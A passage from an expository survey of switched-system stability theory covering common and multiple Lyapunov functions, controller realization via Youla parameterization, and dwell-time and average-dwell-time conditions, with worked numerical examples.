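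Any Lie algebra splits into a solvable part and a remainder. In 2001 Andrei Agrachev and Daniel Liberzon proved that a common quadratic function still exists if the remainder is *compact*, which roughly means that it consists of rotations in suitable coordinates. For example, x'x decreases in all the modes −I + S, where each S rotates three-dimensional space about a different axis. They also proved that if the remainder is not compact, some other set of stable modes generates the same algebra and is unstable under switching. For this reason, Liberzon writes in his history of the subject that stability conditions based on commutation relations had reached "the end of the road".

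The cart's soft and medium controllers, together with the identity matrix, generate the algebra of all 2 × 2 matrices, and so do its soft and stiff controllers. Yet the first pair is stable under arbitrary switching and the second is not, so no test based only on the algebra can distinguish them. *Stability of Planar Switched Systems* states more generally that when the remainder is not compact, the system can be stable or unstable.

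These conditions are also fragile. Liberzon and colleagues note that almost any small error in the matrices destroys a solvable algebra. A common quadratic function, by contrast, survives any sufficiently small change in the modes, because the inequalities that define it are strict. Shorten and colleagues judge the solvability requirement unrealistic in practice. It is mainly useful for explaining why some families of modes are safe.

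### A complete test for two planar modes

In the late 1990s, Robert Shorten and Narendra found a way to tell whether two stable modes with two state variables each have a common quadratic Lyapunov function, without searching for one. The function exists if and only if neither A₁A₂ nor A₁A₂⁻¹ has a negative real eigenvalue, where A₁ and A₂ are the modes' matrices.

The easier half of the theorem is that the condition is necessary. Multiplying A'P + PA < 0 by the inverse of A' on the left and the inverse of A on the right gives (A⁻¹)'P + PA⁻¹ < 0, so a P that works for A also works for its inverse. A common P for A₁ and A₂ therefore works for A₁, A₂ and A₂⁻¹, and for every sum of these with positive weights. Such sums must be stable, so they cannot have an eigenvalue of zero. But if A₁A₂ has an eigenvalue −k with k > 0, then A₁ + kA₂⁻¹ has an eigenvalue of zero, and if A₁A₂⁻¹ has such an eigenvalue,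 then A₁ + kA₂ has an eigenvalue of zero. The harder half is that the condition is also sufficient in the plane.

For Branicky's modes, A₁A₂ = [−99 −110; 110 −9999], which has eigenvalues of about −100 and −9,998. Both are negative, so the test gives the same result as the certificate above.

For two controllers on the cart, with stiffnesses s₁ and s₂ and dampings d₁ and d₂, the test reduces to one inequality. A common quadratic function exists exactly when

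(√s₁ − √s₂)² < d₁d₂.

The soft and medium controllers pass the test, with 1 on the left and 2 on the right. The soft and stiff controllers fail, with 16 on the left and 2 on the right. An engineer would have to raise the stiff controller's damping from 2 to more than 16 for this pair to pass.

A related test works with any number of state variables if A₁ − A₂ has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. This happens whenever two linear feedback laws act through a single motor. Shorten and colleagues report that only the product A₁A₂ then needs checking, and that the test restates the circle criterion from absolute-stability theory. For two general modes with three state variables, the known exact conditions already require a search over three parameters, which Shorten and colleagues consider infeasible.

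### Stable modes without a quadratic function

A single linear mode is stable exactly when it has a quadratic Lyapunov function, but two modes can be stable under arbitrary switching without having a common quadratic Lyapunov function. According to Shorten and colleagues, R. W. Brockett had already noted this, and W. P. Dayawansa and C. F. Martin constructed an explicit example.

The cart is another example. If both controllers have a damping of 1 and their stiffnesses are 1 and s, then by the inequality above, a common quadratic function exists only if s is below 4. The worst schedule is again the stiffer spring on the way in and the softer one on the way out. With s = 5, each swing under this schedule reaches 0.81 times as far as the one before, so the cart comes to rest under every schedule. The swings start to grow only when s exceeds about 6.7. Between 4 and 6.7, the system is stable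 under arbitrary switching but has no common quadratic Lyapunov function.

The gap can be just as wide in three dimensions. In Margaliot and Yfoulis's example, the circle criterion, and hence a quadratic Lyapunov function, covers only about 60 percent of the safe range of gains.

Shorten and colleagues partly justify the use of quadratic Lyapunov functions for two planar modes. They show that when A₁ and A₂ have no common quadratic function, arbitrary switching either between A₁ and A₂ or between A₁ and A₂⁻¹ is not exponentially stable. The failure may occur only in the second pair, so the lack of a common quadratic function does not prove that switching between A₁ and A₂ fails to be exponentially stable.

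Searching among polynomials of degree 4, 6 and higher can narrow the gap. By the converse theorem, every linear switched system that is stable under arbitrary switching has a polynomial Lyapunov function. But Paolo Mason, Ugo Boscain and Yacine Chitour showed that no single degree is enough for all such systems, even in the plane. So an engineer who has tried every polynomial up to degree 20 without success still can't conclude that the system is unstable.

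### Rewriting the controllers

So far the modes have been fixed, but the engineer who designs the controllers also chooses how to implement them. Hespanha and Morse showed that any finite set of linear controllers, each of which stabilizes the same known linear plant, can be implemented so that the closed loop is exponentially stable under every switching signal.

The theorem relies on the difference between a controller's transfer function and its realization. The *transfer function* describes how the controller's output responds to its input. Many controllers also have internal state variables, for example to smooth a noisy measurement. A *realization* is a particular set of internal variables and equations that produces the response described by the transfer function, and every transfer function has many realizations. The choice of realization hardly matters when a single controller runs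 all the time, but it determines what happens after each switch when controllers take turns.

The construction is easiest to follow for a plant with one input and one output that is already stable. Let H be its transfer function, y its measured output, u the command and r the reference, the value that y should follow. The computer runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and calculates

e = r − (y − Hu),

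the reference minus the part of the measurement that the commands do not explain. Every stabilizing controller K can then be written as u = Se, where the filter S = K/(1 + KH) is stable. This description of all stabilizing controllers is the *Youla parameterization*. To switch controllers, the computer switches filters.

If the model is exact, y − Hu contains only noise, the effects of outside disturbances, and a decaying effect of the initial conditions. None of these depends on the command, so e is the same signal no matter which filter is active. Because the filters respond only to e, switching no longer feeds back to them through the plant.

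The engineer must still make switching among the filters themselves safe, and can do so by choosing each filter's coordinates. Each filter is stable, so it has a quadratic Lyapunov function whose sublevel sets are ellipses. Rescaling and rotating the filter's internal variables can turn these ellipses into circles without changing its transfer function. After the engineer does this for each filter separately, x'x is a common Lyapunov function for all of them.

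If Branicky's two matrices described filters in a computer, multiplying x₁ by √10 in the first and x₂ by √10 in the second would turn both matrices into [−1 31.6; −31.6 −1], and switching between them would no longer cause instability. This is impossible with a physical plant, because position and velocity cannot be rescaled at a switch. The computer could also guarantee stability by resetting the filter's memory to zero at every switch.

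For plants that are not stable by themselves, the computer first needs one stabilizing controller as a base. Pour Safaei, Hespanha and Stewart, in *On Controller Initialization in Multivariable Switching Systems*, describe a version of the construction with an *observer*, a model of the plant that continually corrects its estimate of the state from the measurements. The command is the base controller's feedback from the estimated state plus the output of a stable filter, which takes the observer's prediction error as its input. Let x be the plant's state, z the filter's memory and ε the error of the estimate. Without outside signals, the closed loop has the form

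- x' = (A − BK)x + (terms in z and ε)
- z' = A_σ z + (a term in ε)
- ε' = (A − LC)ε

where K is the base feedback and L sets the strength of the observer's corrections. This is the triangular case again, with blocks in place of single numbers. The diagonal blocks A − BK and A − LC are stable and the same for every controller. Only A_σ changes, and the choice of coordinates gives all its versions a common quadratic function. One can then assemble a common function for the whole loop, as in the proof for triangular modes. The terms above the diagonal may change at every switch without doing any harm.

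Hespanha and Morse tested the method in a simulation of an aircraft's roll angle. One controller was slow but insensitive to measurement noise, and the other was fast but sensitive to it. The fast controller was used until shortly after the noise increased, then the slow one took over until the noise had died down. The designers could make the rule for choosing between them as simple as they liked, because no switching schedule can destabilize the loop.

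The same method makes the cart's soft and stiff controllers safe to combine, but it changes how the stiff one acts. With the soft controller as the base, the stiff one acts only through a filter that responds to the observer's prediction error. If the cart is a meter from the mark and the observer's estimate is already correct, switching to the stiff controller has no immediate effect. The combined controller responds to later disturbances as the stiff one would, but it does not apply the stiff spring's pull to the existing displacement, which fed the growing swings in the diverging example. The theorem therefore replaces the original modes with other closed loops that have the same transfer functions, and does not prove that the original modes were safe to switch between.

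Stability also does not guarantee smooth transitions between controllers. Pour Safaei and colleagues choose the filter's memory at each switch to minimize a weighted sum of tracking error and control effort. To keep the loop stable, they then need to either limit the average switching frequency or add a constraint to the minimization.

### Why the theorem does not cover a neural policy

The construction depends on the plant model, because e is independent of the commands only if the model predicts their effect correctly. Exponential stability survives small changes, so Hespanha and Morse can allow a slight mismatch, but they do not calculate how much. The European Patent Office's *Techniques for Switching Between Controllers* (2008) is a patent application based on the same factorization. Its abstract limits the guarantee for any switching signal to the case "in the absence of plant model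 uncertainty" and treats robustness separately. The plant must also be linear and not change over time. Hespanha and Morse leave open what happens if the plant itself switches.

A learned task policy usually fails the conditions on the controllers as well. It is nonlinear, so it has no transfer function to calculate S from. More importantly, the filter S is stable only because K is a stabilizing controller, which nobody has verified for the policy. If K isn't stabilizing, S can diverge by itself, whatever coordinates its memory uses. Many policies also map the current measurements directly to a command, so they have no memory to rescale or reset.

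An engineer could instead train a network as the filter, with the prediction error as its input, and require it to be stable. This policy would differ from one trained to command the plant directly, and it would still need an accurate model of the plant.

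## 1991 to 1998: one Lyapunov function per mode

If a system with two modes diverges under some switching signal, the modes cannot have a common Lyapunov function, but the system may still come to rest under many other signals. To prove that it does under a particular switching rule, one can use *multiple Lyapunov functions*, one for each mode, and check how their values change from one switch to the next.

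### Comparing values at the switches

A mode's function can rise while another mode is active, so the theory needs a condition that limits the rise. The condition in *Asymptotic Stability of m-Switched Systems using Lyapunov-Like Functions* (Peleties and DeCarlo, 1991) compares the functions of different modes. When a mode takes over, its function must be no higher than the previous mode's function was when the previous mode took over.

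Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, compared each mode's function only with its own earlier values. Whenever a mode switches on, its function must be lower than it was when the mode last switched off. Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, relaxed this condition, requiring only that the function be no higher than it was when the mode last switched on. The later condition is easier to meet because the function falls while its mode is active.

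Comparing values of the same Lyapunov function also makes its arbitrary scale irrelevant. If V is a Lyapunov function for a mode, so is 10V, and choosing one over the other can change the result of a comparison with another mode's function.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many modes with the same equilibrium, and the signal switches finitely often in any bounded stretch of time. Each mode i has a function Vi that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and along every motion:

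- Vi does not rise while mode i is active.
- Each time mode i takes over, Vi is no higher than it was the previous time mode i took over.

Branicky proved that small disturbances then stay small.

For two modes, the proof uses three nested balls around the equilibrium. Suppose the state must stay within a distance R, and let m be the smallest value of V₂ at that distance. Since V₂ is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, it is below m everywhere in some smaller ball of radius r. If mode 2 takes over inside this ball, the state can't reach distance R while mode 2 is active, because V₂ would have to rise to m. In the same way, there is an even smaller ball from which mode 1 keeps the state within r.

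If the state starts in the smallest ball with mode 1 active, it is still within r when mode 2 first takes over, so it stays within R during mode 2's first turn. At the start of every later turn, the active mode's function is no higher than it was at the start of that mode's first turn, so the same limits always hold. Making the balls small enough for either mode covers the case in which mode 2 goes first. In discrete time the state could jump over the edge of a ball in one step, so Branicky leaves a ring around each ball that is too wide for any mode to jump across.

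For Branicky's planar modes, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² both lie between ‖x‖² and 10‖x‖², so each ball must be √10 times smaller than the next. A state that must stay within 1 of the equilibrium has to start within 0.1. With five such modes, it would have to start within about 0.003. The condition doesn't limit a function's value when its mode first becomes active, so each new mode can add growth, and Branicky notes that the theorem fails for infinitely many modes. For a continuous range of modes, such as a controller whose gain an operator sets with a dial, he proved a similar theorem that also requires Peleties and DeCarlo's stronger condition.

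The theorem does not guarantee that the state returns to the equilibrium, because the values of the functions might level off above zero. Branicky says that Peleties and DeCarlo's proof showed that the state converges but not that small disturbances stay small, and that his theorem repairs their proof.

One way to get convergence as well is to require a fixed margin, for example that Vi start each turn at no more than 90 percent of its value at the start of the previous turn. If the switching never stops, these starting values shrink to zero, and so does the state. If the switching stops, the last mode has to be stable by itself.

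### Testing the condition on the planar example

Under the diverging rule, which uses mode 1 in the second and fourth quadrants, V₁ is 90.5 when mode 1 first becomes active and 7,423 the next time, a tenth of a second later. This 82-fold increase violates the condition. Under the reversed rule, starting from (0, 1), V₁ is 1 when mode 1 first becomes active and about 0.008 the next time. V₂ shrinks by the same factor between activations of mode 2, so the reversed rule is stable.

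The reversed rule needs only one function, the squared distance x'x, which falls in each mode throughout the quadrants where the rule uses that mode. Using mode 1 above the horizontal axis and mode 2 below it requires more than one quadratic function. Branicky showed that switching on any line through the equilibrium keeps the system stable for these modes. Each mode carries the state through half a turn, from x to −0.905x, before the other switches on. If the state starts at (−1, 0), V₁ is 10 when mode 1 switches on, 8.2 when it switches off and 6.7 when it switches on again. V₂ also shrinks from turn to turn, although it rises ninetyfold during mode 1's half turn before falling back.

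No single quadratic function can prove that this rule is stable. The function x'Px and its rate of change in a given mode are the same at x and −x. If x'Px fell in mode 1 everywhere above the axis, it would also fall in mode 1 below it, and the same symmetry applies to mode 2. So x'Px would be a common quadratic Lyapunov function, which these two modes don't have.

The same rule shows why scale matters in Peleties and DeCarlo's condition. At successive switches, the function of the mode that takes over has the values 10, 0.82 and 6.7, which violate the condition. Replacing V₂ with 10V₂ gives 10, 8.2 and 6.7, which satisfy it. The two functions then agree everywhere on the switching line, so the active function's value never jumps. The TU Delft slides treat this as a simple special case, in which the active function serves as one continuous Lyapunov function.

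### From trajectories to regions

The value of V₁ when mode 1 next takes over depends on where mode 2 leaves the state. This is easy to calculate in the planar example, but in general it means solving the equations of motion, which Lyapunov functions are meant to avoid. Johansson and Rantzer (1996), in *Computation of Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, replaced knowledge of the trajectory with inequalities that hold over whole regions of the state space.

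Suppose flat boundaries through the equilibrium divide the state space into regions, with one mode in each, and let region i have the function x'Pix. This function needs to fall only inside its own region. To express this, choose a matrix Ci such that every entry of Cix is at least zero when x is in the region. If Ri is a symmetric matrix with no negative entries, then x'Ci'RiCix is also at least zero there. The inequality

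Ai'Pi + PiAi + Ci'RiCi < 0

therefore makes the function fall inside the region but allows it to rise elsewhere. Engineers call this device the *S-procedure*.

The reversed quadrant rule is a simple example, with x'x as the function in every region. Mode 1 is active in the first quadrant, where both coordinates are nonnegative, so C₁ can be the identity matrix. The matrix A₁ + A₁' = [−2 −90; −90 −2] is not negative definite, because mode 1 increases the distance in other quadrants. Adding R₁ = [0 90; 90 0] gives [−2 0; 0 −2], which is negative definite. The distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t) in the first quadrant and, by symmetry, in the third. The calculation for mode 2 differs only in a sign.

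The functions of neighboring regions also have to fit together. If the boundary consists of the states with c'x = 0, the two functions agree on it whenever

Pj = Pi + cs' + sc'

for some vector s, since the added terms contribute 2(c'x)(s'x), which is zero on the boundary. In the rule with one switching line, 10V₂ equals V₁ + 99x₂², which has this form. If control crosses the boundary only from mode i to mode j, it is enough that the value does not rise there, and the condition becomes

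Pi − Pj + cs' + sc' ≥ 0,

where "≥ 0" means positive semidefinite.

Because the unknowns Pi, Ri and s enter all these conditions linearly, a computer can solve the conditions by convex optimization, as in the search for a common quadratic function. A solution proves that the state converges exponentially. Johansson and Rantzer point out that efficient algorithms for such problems had only recently become available. Earlier work had constructed multiple Lyapunov functions only for simple examples and had no general method for finding them.

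One of their examples uses the mode [−5 −4; −1 −2] where x₁ is negative and [−2 −4; 20 −2] where x₁ is positive. These modes have no common quadratic Lyapunov function, and the circle criterion also fails to prove stability. But the function that equals x₁² + 3x₂² where x₁ is negative and 10x₁² + 3x₂² where x₁ is positive is continuous and decreases along every trajectory. The Popov criterion, another classical test from absolute-stability theory, also proves stability here, and its standard proof uses a function of the same form.

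In another example, mode 2 is unstable and its trajectories spiral outward, but the switched system still converges. Mode 1, [−1 −100; 10 −1], turns the state counterclockwise until it reaches the line x₂ = −10x₁. Mode 2, [1 10; −100 1], then turns it back clockwise to the line x₂ = 2x₁, where the system returns to mode 1. Each full cycle brings the state about 40 percent closer to the equilibrium. The solver found a function for each mode that decreases in the region where that mode operates, and the active function's value also drops at each switch.

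Garg and Panagou (2019) relaxed the conditions further in *Finite-Time Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems with Unstable Modes*, letting the functions rise by bounded amounts both between switches and at them. They showed that the state still reaches the equilibrium if these bounds hold and the system spends enough total time in one mode that would bring the state there in finite time by itself.

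If the solver finds no solution, the system may still be stable. Xu and Antsaklis, in *Stabilization of second-order LTI switched systems*, object more generally that most Lyapunov methods for switched systems give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. Dividing the state space into smaller regions or using a richer class of functions gives the solver more freedom. Papachristodoulou and Prajna (2009), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems*, search for piecewise polynomial functions by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which can't be negative. Their method also handles nonlinear modes and curved boundaries.

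The inequalities over regions require a known switching rule. When the rule is unknown, one can instead bound how much larger one mode's function can be than another's at the same state, and then limit how often the system switches. In *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani proved that such functions exist whenever the system satisfies a certain exponential bound for all switching signals with limits on both the number of switches and the time spent in unstable modes.

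### Enforcing the condition by refusing switches

Branicky also suggested building stable systems by enforcing his conditions. A decision module could do this while the machine runs, without predicting the motion. For each mode i, it stores the value of Vi from the moment that mode last became active. When a request for mode i arrives, the module calculates Vi at the current state and switches only if the result is at most 90 percent of the stored value. Otherwise, the current mode stays active.

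For the discrete-time pair K₁ and K₂, one refusal can be enough to bring the state to zero. At the state (a, b), the two modes have Lyapunov functions V₁ = a² + 10b² and V₂ = 10a² + b². Suppose the requests alternate at every step, starting with mode 1 at (0, 1), where V₁ is 10. Mode 1 moves the state to (3, 0). The module grants the first request for mode 2 because it has no stored value to compare, and the state moves to (0, 9). The next request is for mode 1, but V₁ is now 810, compared with 10 at the start, so the module refuses. One more step of mode 2 brings the state to zero.

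If every mode is stable, the module eventually grants any request it has refused, because the active mode keeps bringing the state toward the equilibrium until Vi is low enough to allow the switch. The system is then stable regardless of the order and timing of the requests. This makes the module useful when the requests come from a person or a program whose behavior nobody has analyzed.

The module needs a Lyapunov function for every mode and an accurate measurement of the state. Near the equilibrium, measurement noise can make it unclear whether a function has fallen. The theorem also assumes that nothing disturbs the machine after the start. After a long quiet period, the stored values are close to zero, so if a disturbance then pushes the machine away from equilibrium, the module will block every switch until the state has almost returned. Erasing the stored values after each disturbance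 would allow switching again, but it would also allow the growth that comes with each mode's first turn, and this growth could accumulate if disturbances are frequent.

With a learned task policy and a verified fallback controller, the module can safely block only the switch from the fallback back to the policy. If it blocked a switch to the fallback, an unverified controller would stay in control, perhaps while the state was getting worse.

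The module therefore has to monitor the fallback's Lyapunov function while the policy is active, and call the fallback before that function reaches 90 percent of its stored value. This requires a bound on how much the policy can raise the function between measurements. The policy needs no Lyapunov function of its own, because the fallback's function always stays below a limit that drops each time the fallback takes over. However, a policy that keeps the function just below this limit never triggers the fallback, so the state stays bounded but may never settle.

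## From 1993: limits on how often to switch

If every mode is stable, keeping each controller in charge for a minimum time lets the growth after one switch die out before the next switch can add to it. This safeguard requires only a clock, so it is simpler than a decision module that compares Lyapunov functions at every request, which requires an accurate measurement of the state.

A. Stephen Morse developed this idea for plants that engineers can't model well enough to choose a controller in advance. A program called a supervisor tries several candidate controllers while the plant runs, and its switching must not destabilize the loop. Morse presented his method in 1993, and in 1996 he proved that switching among stable linear modes preserves stability if the time between switches is long enough.

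### A minimum time between switches

The *dwell time* is the minimum time between consecutive switches. Each stable linear mode has constants M and β such that, while the mode is active,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ M e^(−βt) ‖x(0)‖.

After ln(M)/β seconds, the right side has fallen to ‖x(0)‖, so from then on the state is closer to the equilibrium than when the mode started. If the dwell time is longer than this for every mode, the state is closer to the equilibrium at each switch than at the previous one, and it converges regardless of the order of the modes.

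For Branicky's two planar modes, M is √10 and β is 1, so the dwell time must exceed 1.151 seconds. With a dwell time of 1.2 seconds, the distance from the equilibrium may triple shortly after a switch, but by the next switch it is at least 5 percent smaller than at the previous one.

### Average dwell time

A fixed dwell time rules out two switches in quick succession, even if the system hasn't switched for an hour. In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, replaced it with a looser limit. Let N(t,T) be the number of switches between the times t and T. A switching signal has the *average dwell time* τa if

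N(t,T) ≤ N0 + (T − t)/τa

for every such interval. The constant N0, called the chatter bound, is an allowance for bursts. With N0 = 1, the limit is the same as a fixed dwell time of τa.

Suppose that τa is 10 seconds and N0 is 3. The system may switch three times almost at once, but the fourth switch must come at least 10 seconds after the first. As *Stabilizing switching signals* points out, the allowance does not reset with each interval. Over the whole run, there can be at most three more switches than a rate of one per 10 seconds would give. Time without switching restores the allowance, so another burst of three is possible after 30 seconds without a switch.

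Hespanha and Morse needed the looser limit partly because rules based on hysteresis, which the next section covers, do not guarantee a minimum time between switches.

### How slow is slow enough

The theorem uses one Lyapunov function Vi for each mode i and two constants, λ > 0 and μ ≥ 1, such that

- Vi' ≤ −λVi while mode i is active
- Vi ≤ μVj at every state, for every pair of modes i and j.

The first condition sets how fast each function falls. The second limits how much the value can rise when one mode's function replaces another's at a switch. Let W be the value of the active mode's function. Between switches, W shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). At a switch the state does not jump, but W may rise by a factor of up to μ. After a time T with N switches,

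W(T) ≤ μ^N e^(−λT) W(0).

An average dwell time limits N to N0 + T/τa. Substituting this gives

W(T) ≤ μ^(N0) e^(−(λ − ln(μ)/τa)T) W(0).

The right side goes to zero exactly when λ is larger than ln(μ)/τa, so the switched system is stable if

τa > ln(μ)/λ.

This limit is the time that a function falling at the rate λ takes to drop from μ to 1. So the system must wait long enough between switches, on average, to undo the worst rise that a switch can cause. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Hafstein and Tanwani, 2023) gives a version for nonlinear modes with the same meaning. In that version, the rise may depend on the value before the switch, and the limit is the longest time needed to undo any such rise.

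For a finite set of stable linear modes, suitable functions always exist, because the Lyapunov equation gives one for each mode and any two positive definite quadratic functions differ by at most a constant factor. Hespanha and Morse proved that some finite average dwell time is therefore enough for stability. They also showed that if every mode decays faster than e^(−rt), sufficiently slow switching guarantees any decay rate below r. With nonlinear modes, the second condition can fail. For example, no constant μ works for x² and x⁴, because their ratio is unbounded.

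The chatter bound does not affect the required τa, but it does affect how far the state can travel before it settles. If every Vi lies between a‖x‖² and b‖x‖², taking square roots gives uniform exponential stability with

M = √(b μ^(N0)/a) and β = (λ − ln(μ)/τa)/2.

For Branicky's modes, M is 10 when N0 is 1 and 1,000 when N0 is 5. A burst of five switches a quarter turn apart can take the state about 740 times as far from the equilibrium as it started, so the large value is not just an artifact of the proof. An engineer whose machine has limited room to move therefore has to choose N0 as carefully as τa. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) proved in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that one M can work for all values of N0 only if the system is stable under arbitrary switching, because any switching signal, up to any finite time, satisfies the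 limit for some large enough N0.

### Testing the limit on the planar example

In Branicky's example, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂². Each function decays exactly as e^(−2t) in its own mode, so λ = 2. Neither is more than ten times the other, so μ = 10. The theorem requires an average dwell time above ln(10)/2, or 1.151 seconds, the same number as before.

The table shows what happens when the system switches at regular intervals, starting from the state on the vertical axis with mode 2 active. A quarter turn takes 0.0497 seconds in either mode.

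| Quarter turns between switches | Seconds between switches | Distance multiplied, per switch, by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.905 |
| 22 | 1.093 | 0.335 |
| 23 | 1.142 | 1.009 |
| 24 | 1.192 | 0.304 |
| 25 | 1.242 | 0.913 |

With 23 quarter turns between switches, the state still diverges, but takes about five minutes to move ten times as far away. The required dwell time therefore lies between 1.142 and 1.151 seconds, and the theorem overestimates it by less than 1 percent.

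The limit on average dwell time is exact. If every interval lasts an odd number of quarter turns, the state is on the short axis of the new mode's ellipse at each switch, and the active function rises by the full factor of ten. Mixing intervals of 23 and 25 quarter turns can bring the average arbitrarily close to 1.151 seconds, and the state diverges as long as the average stays below that value.

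The table also shows that slower switching is not always safer. The system is stable when it switches every 0.099 seconds but not when it switches every 1.142 seconds. The theorem guarantees stability for all switching signals above the limit, but below it, stability depends on the timing.

### Why the limit is often too cautious

The planar example is unusual because the worst case can occur at every switch. μ is the largest ratio between two functions over all states, and in general the system may never switch at the states where that ratio occurs.

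The limit also depends on the choice of Lyapunov functions. For the cart with the soft controller (stiffness 1, damping 1), the function q² + qv + v² falls like e^(−t). With the medium controller (stiffness 4, damping 2), 2q² + qv + 0.5v² falls like e^(−2t). No quadratic function falls faster in either mode. The two functions differ by a factor of up to 2.2, so the theorem requires an average of 0.80 seconds between switches. But the controllers also share the Lyapunov function 2q² + qv + v², so they are safe under arbitrary switching. Using that function for both modes gives μ = 1, which reduces the limit to zero. Functions that fall fast tend to differ more from each other, so an engineer has to balance λ against μ.

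The limit depends even on the scale of the functions. For the soft controller and the stiff one (stiffness 25, damping 2), the fastest-falling functions are q² + qv + v² and 25q² + 2qv + v². Unscaled, they give μ = 32.3 and a limit of 3.48 seconds. Multiplying the second function by 0.177 lowers μ to 5.7 and halves the limit to 1.74 seconds, though the cart is unchanged.

### A separate limit for each mode

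That calculation uses λ = 1, the rate of the slower mode, although the stiff controller's function falls twice as fast. *Mode-dependent* average dwell times avoid this waste. According to *Stabilizing switching signals*, it is enough that each mode j satisfies its own limit,

τj > ln(μj)/λj,

where τj is the average length of a turn in mode j, apart from an allowance for bursts, and μj limits the rise when mode j takes over. The soft controller still has to stay for 1.74 seconds on average, but the stiff one needs only 0.87 seconds.

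More time in one mode can also make up for less time in the other. Over a cycle of two switches, the active function rises by a factor of at most 32.7 and falls by a factor of e^(t₁ + 2t₂), where t₁ is the time under the soft controller and t₂ the time under the stiff one. The cart is therefore stable if t₁ + 2t₂ exceeds 3.49 seconds in every cycle.

This limit is fairly tight. Suppose the cart starts at rest one meter from the mark, with the stiff controller on for 1.003 seconds and then the soft one for 1.209 seconds. The stiff controller takes the cart through the mark and back to it, and the soft one lets it coast out to the side where it started. The cart ends each cycle 0.2 percent farther from the mark than it began, and t₁ + 2t₂ is 3.21 seconds.

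### Computing better limits

Finding the best functions is hard because λ, μ and the functions are all unknown, and some of the inequalities multiply unknowns together. Hafstein and Tanwani simplified the problem by fixing μ and replacing quadratic functions with piecewise linear ones. For a planar system, they divide the plane into triangles that meet at the equilibrium. The unknowns are the values of each mode's function at the corners of the triangles. All the conditions are then linear in the unknowns, so *linear programming*, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can find the fastest guaranteed decay. Repeating the calculation for different values of μ gives the best limit.

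The first test used the modes [−0.1 −1; 2 −0.1] and [−0.1 −2; 1 −0.1], which can diverge under fast switching. Linear programming gave an average dwell time of 4.53 seconds with the finest division of the plane, compared with 5.19 seconds from a search among quadratic functions. But the quadratic search used a simplified condition, which ties each function's decay to the size of the state instead of to the function's own value. The original theorem gives a shorter time than either search, 3.47 seconds, using V₁ = 2x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 2x₂², for which λ is 0.2 and μ is 2. This limit is exact for the same reason as in Branicky's example.

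Piecewise linear functions are more useful for systems that have no common quadratic Lyapunov function. The modes [−1 −1; 1 −1] and [−1 −10; 0.1 −1], an example from W. P. Dayawansa and C. F. Martin, have no such function but are stable under arbitrary switching. Hafstein and Tanwani's linear program found a common piecewise linear function for them, so no waiting is necessary. Their quadratic search gave a minimum wait of 17.04 seconds between switches. Most of that wait again comes from the simplified condition, since the theorem with V₁ = x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = 0.1x₁² + 10x₂² gives 1.15 seconds, but no choice of quadratic functions can reduce it to zero. Linear programming also proved that a set of five modes with three state variables is stable under arbitrary switching, while the quadratic search gave a minimum wait of 4.69 seconds.

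### What the converse theorems settle

If one cannot find suitable functions, the method itself might be too weak. Della Rossa and Tanwani determined how strong it is. For linear modes, suppose that every switching signal satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ M g^N e^(−rt) ‖x(0)‖,

where N is the number of switches so far, g ≥ 1 is a cost per switch, and r > 0 is a rate of decay. Then each mode has a norm, a measure of the size of the state, that decays at the rate r while the mode is active and is never more than g times any other mode's norm. The converse is the theorem derived above. Multiple Lyapunov functions can therefore prove every limit on switching that follows from a bound of this kind, provided that one searches among all norms. A search among quadratic functions can miss some.

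They conjecture, but have not proved, that every system that is stable for a given τa and every N0 satisfies such a bound. If the conjecture is false, some systems are stable above a certain average dwell time but cannot be proved stable using functions of this kind.

The same paper also corrects a common assumption, that a safe dwell time is also a safe average dwell time. Della Rossa and Tanwani studied the modes

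A₁ = [−0.1 1; −2 −0.1] and A₂ = [−0.03 1; −1 −0.03].

They proved by computation that the system is stable with a fixed dwell time of 2.1 seconds, meaning that each mode must run for at least that long. But the system diverges if mode 1 runs for 1.11 seconds and mode 2 for 4.71 seconds, even though the average time between switches is then 2.9 seconds. Mode 1 takes the state through a quarter turn, from the short axis of its ellipse to the long one. Mode 2 then moves the state around a slowly shrinking circle for three quarters of a turn, back to mode 1's short axis. The state's distance from the origin grows by about 10 percent per cycle. The fixed dwell time prevents this because mode 1 cannot stop after only 1.11 seconds.

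The best computed average dwell time for this pair was 5.47 seconds, 2.6 times the fixed dwell time. Some of the difference is real, because the state still diverges at averages of up to nearly 4.5 seconds if mode 2 runs for five quarter turns in most cycles and three in the others. An engineer who wants to allow bursts of switching therefore has to calculate the average limit separately.

### When one mode is unstable

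Waiting longer between switches does not help if the active mode is unstable, as it might be under an unverified task policy. The system can still converge if it spends enough of its time in stable modes.

Suppose that the active function falls at the rate λs in stable modes and rises at a rate of at most λu in unstable ones. If the unstable modes are active for a share ρ of the time, the argument above gives

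W(T) ≤ μ^N e^(−λs(1−ρ)T + λuρT) W(0).

The decay must outweigh both the growth in the unstable modes and the rises at the switches. *Stabilizing switching signals* gives the resulting conditions:

ρ < λs/(λs + λu) and τa > ln(μ)/(λs(1−ρ) − λuρ).

The table shows the required average dwell time for λs = 2, λu = 1 and μ = 10.

| Share of time in unstable modes | Required average time between switches |
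|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 s |
| 1/3 | 2.30 s |
| 1/2 | 4.61 s |
| 0.6 | 11.5 s |
| 2/3 or more | no guarantee |

The share of time spent in unstable modes must stay within the limit over every interval, apart from a fixed allowance T0 of extra time. As with N0, using the allowance makes the state travel farther. With the rates in the table, spending one extra second in an unstable mode instead of a stable one can multiply the distance by about 4.5.

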